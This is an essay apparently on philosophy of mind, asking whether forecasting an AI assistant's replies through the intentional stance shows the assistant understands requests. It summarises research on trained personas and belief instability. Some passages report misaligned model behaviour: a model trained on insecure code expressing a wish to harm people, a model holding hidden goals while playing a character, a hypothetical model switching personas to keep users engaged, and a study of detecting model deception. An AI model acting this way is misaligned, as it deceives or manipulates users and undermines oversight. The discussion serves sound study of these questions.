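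To test whether a language model takes the intentional stance when it forecasts an assistant's answer, we can check whether the forecast changes when the assistant's information changes. The fact that the model calculates probabilities doesn't settle the question, just as the fact that people use neurons doesn't show that they don't take the intentional stance. An experimenter could reuse the request about the half-full jar of passata, and tell the forecasting model that the jar is actually empty but that the assistant has seen only the user's message. A forecaster that keeps track of what the assistant has been told will still predict a recipe with passata. As with human forecasters, experimenters would need many variations to rule out the possibility that the model is following simple rules.

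If language models pass such tests and forecast better than people, the intentional stance could still be the best method, but people would not be its best users. Step 4 would no longer support the claim that a user's quick expectations are the best forecasts available. If the models succeed by simulating themselves, their forecasts should get worse as companies train their assistants to behave differently from one another. If they rely on learned patterns alone, they are a counterexample to step 4 wherever they beat people who take the intentional stance. Hong and Roth had people and language models make the same forecasts, but only about yes-or-no questions. To test step 4, researchers would need to do the same with ordinary requests, like the dinner request, and compare the forecasts with a base rate.

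## Why the intentional stance works here, and whether that shows understanding

Someone who predicts that the assistant will suggest a meatless one-pan dinner is relying on it to behave like a helpful cook. It behaves this way because developers trained a language model on a vast amount of human writing and then trained it further to help people, not because a programmer gave it rules about flatmates or pans. Supporters and critics of step 5, the claim that the assistant understands requests, can both cite this training to support their view.

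### Continuing what people write

What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model that predicts text well has to pick up patterns in beliefs and desires. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story completed by a model that had no training as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he has wanted the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that the model could only continue such a story by representing what Linda and David each believe and want.

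As Shanahan explained, a model without instruction tuning can also continue a script in which an assistant answers a user. The conversational setting still matters. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message, it continued with the code of a computer notebook file instead of the poem one might expect.

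Instruction tuning makes helpful replies much more dependable in a conversation. Google's FLAN (2021) and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) were early evidence that a model tuned on some kinds of instruction also gets better at following other kinds. Without this transfer, users would have little reason to expect cooperation on a new request. The transfer is incomplete, as models' lower scores on IFBench's unfamiliar conditions showed.

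Developers also publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under both, the assistant should consider what the user is trying to achieve as well as the literal wording. So a user who mentions having one pan and expects a one-pan recipe expects what the developers intended. These documents describe aims, though, and only tests of the assistants can show how far training has achieved them.

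### A trained character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think training produces something like a character. According to their persona selection model, a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. Further training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the product responds. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. It makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even though attributing them to the language model may be a mistake.

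On this account, someone who predicts the dinner reply is asking what a helpful and knowledgeable character would write. This should work for new requests because a character's traits apply to situations the training examples never covered.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. According to the persona selection model, this happens because someone who secretly puts security holes in another person's program is the sort of person who is malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more likely in other conversations too. When the researchers changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the broader malice didn't appear, since a person who writes bad code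 on request is only following instructions. A theory on which training merely attaches replies to requests would not predict this difference.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the descriptions were enough to make the model write in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

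Some evidence also comes from the models' internal activity. Lu and colleagues found a direction in it that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction existed before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased in favour of their own theory, because researchers may find it easier to interpret the parts of a model that date from its early training, and so overlook what it learned later.

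The comparison with an author also suggests why someone can correctly predict what a reply will attempt but be wrong about whether it will succeed. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not have known the right temperature. When an assistant miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the likely reason is that the underlying model, which is in the author's position, doesn't have the right number, even though the character is trying to answer correctly.

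This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame almost any strange reply on the author's limitations. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that the equation was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to simple sums that look like trick questions and one who is knowledgeable. That may be true, but a forecaster who thought only about a helpful and knowledgeable character would have predicted "Yes".

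### How complete the theory is

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. An actor who wanted a pay rise could make Hamlet argue for one, and nobody could predict this by studying Hamlet. At the other extreme, the language model has no goals, like the laws of physics, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

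Some possibilities fall in between. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, although none of the characters wants to keep anyone talking. A user who understood each character perfectly would still be surprised by the switches.

In one of their own experiments, Marks and colleagues show that training affects more than the Assistant's lines. They wrote a message from a user who flips a coin to decide which task to give the assistant. Heads means working out a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although these were the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many versions of the test, the same model before its training as an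 assistant typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The language model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the model writes, and the researchers don't think the result settles the matter.

Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training on tasks could make assistants less like characters. Developers greatly increased such training in 2025, and the researchers did not get the impression that the theory predicted behaviour less well afterwards, though they did not measure this. Their doubts are mostly about unusual situations and future systems. Even an actor with private goals would probably stay in character when answering a request about dinner.

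### The case for crediting the design stance

A critic can argue that these forecasts may rely on the design stance instead of the intentional stance. If the forecasts succeed because developers trained the assistant to be helpful, users may simply be predicting that a product will do what its makers built it to do.

But a forecaster can't derive a specific prediction from "trained to be helpful" without first working out what the user wants, as with the request for a "lighter" cake. Frankish made the same point with his example of a model trained on an unknown language.

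The critic can reasonably reply that what the user wants may be just an input to the assistant, as temperature is to a thermometer. Lederman and Mahowald, discussing how machines' words get their meaning, mention a thermometer so precise that it displays a temperature nobody has ever thought about. No one can predict the display without knowing the temperature, but that is no reason to attribute beliefs to the thermometer. This reply fits Andrews's view that people often predict behaviour without attributing beliefs.

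But a thermometer only has to match the temperature, while an assistant has to find a way to satisfy the user. To predict the dinner reply, someone has to work out which dishes would meet all the conditions and consider what information the assistant has, as with the passata the user didn't know was gone.

Training explains why the intentional stance works but is not a substitute for it. The critic could describe the design by saying that the assistant gives the reply that best serves the user's aims according to the information it has. That also describes a rational agent, so a forecaster who uses it has to do the same reasoning as one who takes the intentional stance. Dennett always treated good design as an assumption of the intentional stance. Natural selection shaped people, too, and we still predict them by their beliefs and desires.

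Knowing a model's design is still better for predicting some failures, such as trouble with sentence limits outside the range used in its training. For a routine recipe request, most users may rely only on a familiar script.

### The case that good forecasts show belief

Even if the intentional stance does deserve the credit, getting to step 5 requires a theory of what it takes to have a mind. The theory that helps most is interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour. The system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to achieve the goals. On this view, what happens inside the system isn't directly relevant.

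To avoid attributing beliefs and desires too easily, Lederman and Mahowald explain roughly what a good explanation requires. It must be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and make sufficiently accurate predictions in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances, including ones that never happen. Saying that a falling apple "wants" to reach the ground fails this test, because gravity is at least as simple an explanation and better predicts what the apple would do elsewhere. Saying that someone bought a coffee because they wanted one passes, because describing their cells instead would be far more complicated and not accurate enough to make up for it.

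An assistant does fairly well by this standard on everyday requests. If the flatmate becomes vegan, the forecaster expects the eggs and cheese to disappear from the recipe. If the user finds a second pan, the assistant could suggest boiling the rice separately. The forecaster predicts each change by combining the same attributed goal with the new information. But the predictions also have to hold when the user rewords the request or spreads it over several messages, and in those cases assistants are less reliable than the theory ideally requires. Lederman and Mahowald's term "sufficiently" leaves open how many failures are too many.

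They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat behaviour that beliefs explain well as evidence of belief, but they don't claim to have proved interpretationism. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone gives interpretationism a 30% chance of being true. Before seeing how an assistant behaves, this person thinks it has a 20% chance of having beliefs if interpretationism is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Their overall probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13%. After seeing a long run of successful forecasts, they raise the 20% to 90% and leave the other figures alone. Their overall probability more than doubles, to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, but they still think the assistant probably has no beliefs.

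Interpretationism requires that a system with beliefs and desires be able to act, so Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a system that only produces text can do so. They see no reason why a person whose whole life consisted of exchanging text couldn't have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding assistants that make a plan, write and test software, and try again when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an assistant has beliefs about the software and wants to meet the user's specification.

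Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications and leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. An assistant's goals come from the user's instructions, it typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first seems the least serious for everyday requests. A waiter's goals also come from the customers, and we still think the waiter understands the order.

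Representationalists reject interpretationism and hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, no number of correct forecasts could establish step 5, and researchers would have to look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be easier than settling the question from behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires.

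Step 5 is about understanding requests, but interpretationism is a theory of beliefs and desires, so even an interpretationist needs one more step. A natural one is that an assistant understands a request if it has the right beliefs about what the user wants and acts on them. Someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious experience, or a grasp of what words mean, would not accept this step.

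### Beliefs that change with the conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. If a small change in a question produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal based on a single view of the world.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) studied how to tell when a model is deceiving someone. Deception means trying to make others believe something false, so they needed to know what the model itself believed. When they told Google's Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. They did not see the same effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. When they gave it an implausible role, such as a secret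 agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They concluded that some instructions may change what a model believes, while others only lead it to play a role.

They explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can often guess the third. Researchers who study animals can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, then infer what it believes from what it does. Researchers who study language models can't assume much about what a model wants, so they have to guess its beliefs and desires together.

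Everyday forecasting avoids much of this problem because the goal is in the request. The forecaster only needs to know what the assistant will treat as true in this conversation, and most of that is in the messages. Smith and colleagues say that people work this out effortlessly. In their example, a programmer realises that Gemini "thinks" they are using one software tool when they are using another, and corrects the instructions. Forecasting is harder when a company has added instructions that users can't see. If a supermarket has told its assistant to recommend only the shop's ready meals, a user could sensibly predict that it will suggest a home-cooked stew, and be wrong.

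Instability weakens step 5 more than it weakens the forecasts. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the claim that an assistant has beliefs despite this instability. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An assistant could then understand tonight's dinner request even if tomorrow's conversation starts from different assumptions. The other is to say that the assistant has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. It could then still have beliefs, but its statements would be poor evidence of them.

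Friedman and Duede point out another possibility, that language models accept things without believing them. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, as a barrister does when arguing on the assumption that a client is innocent. To write a recipe, an assistant might accept that there is half a jar of passata. Beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. To tell belief from acceptance, an experimenter could vary the evidence about the jar and, separately, how much it would matter if the jar were empty. If the assistant stopped relying on the passata only because a mistake would matter more, that would suggest it had accepted that the passata was there without believing it.

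According to Friedman and Duede, probes for beliefs inside a model are too coarse to make this distinction. They want researchers to combine probes with demanding tests of behaviour across many contexts. Smolin and Wilder found that one degree of belief could predict decisions at several levels of stakes, which is the right kind of evidence, though only for yes-or-no questions. Friedman and Duede also note that, on some theories, people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. If so, a model could be somewhat inconsistent and still have beliefs.

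### Shorthand and make-believe

Shanahan worries that people will take talk of what an assistant "thinks" literally, which they don't do with simpler devices. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but they don't ask the watch to do better next time. Users do tell assistants to try again, and researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its reasoning. When addressing a system as if it were a person helps, people can more easily forget that they are speaking figuratively.

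Users may make forecasts that the shorthand doesn't support. Someone who concludes that the assistant understands their flatmate's diet may expect it to leave out meat next week as well, as a friend would. Whether it does depends on whether the software has saved the information and passes it back to the model.

Shanahan also argues that simple question-answering systems don't have beliefs, because a believer must be able to correct its beliefs by evidence from the world. Wikipedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but saying that it "knows" this is a figure of speech. The flatmate can look in the fridge, while the assistant has only the user's word about the passata. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a related argument that language models do respond to new information within a conversation. For example, an assistant told that the jar is empty can suggest something else.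 Shanahan was writing about systems from 2022 and early 2023, and he allowed that the intentional stance becomes more compelling when a system regularly consults outside sources, as assistants that search the web now do.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) offers a way to keep the forecasts without accepting step 5. On many theories of language, words have meaning only if someone intends to communicate with them or chooses to follow a convention, and Mallory accepts that chatbots do neither. Their output is then literally meaningless, but he denies that people who treat it as meaningful are deluded. He argues that they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop. Similarly, if an actor in *Julius Caesar* stabs Caesar with a banana, the banana counts as a dagger in the play, whatever the farmer who grew it intended.

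Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where to find it on a map, although Italy isn't a boot. Similarly, an assistant that is only playing a cook can help a user make dinner.

Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. She had watched him work on it for months, and he took her behaviour as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more likely imagining a therapist while knowing that ELIZA was a program.

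A fictionalist can accept all the dinner forecasts and say that the assistant understands the request only within the game. This fits the idea that users are dealing with a character. Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will notice about a visitor without concluding that Holmes exists. Good forecasts based on beliefs and desires are therefore not enough to show that anyone has them.

An interpretationist can answer that Holmes does only what Arthur Conan Doyle wrote, whereas the assistant is a real system that answers new requests, and anyone can test it with as many variations as they like. The fictionalist can't simply reply that chatbots have no intentions, because the interpretationist disputes that. Both sides can agree on every forecast about the dinner, so forecasting more replies of this kind correctly won't settle which side is right.
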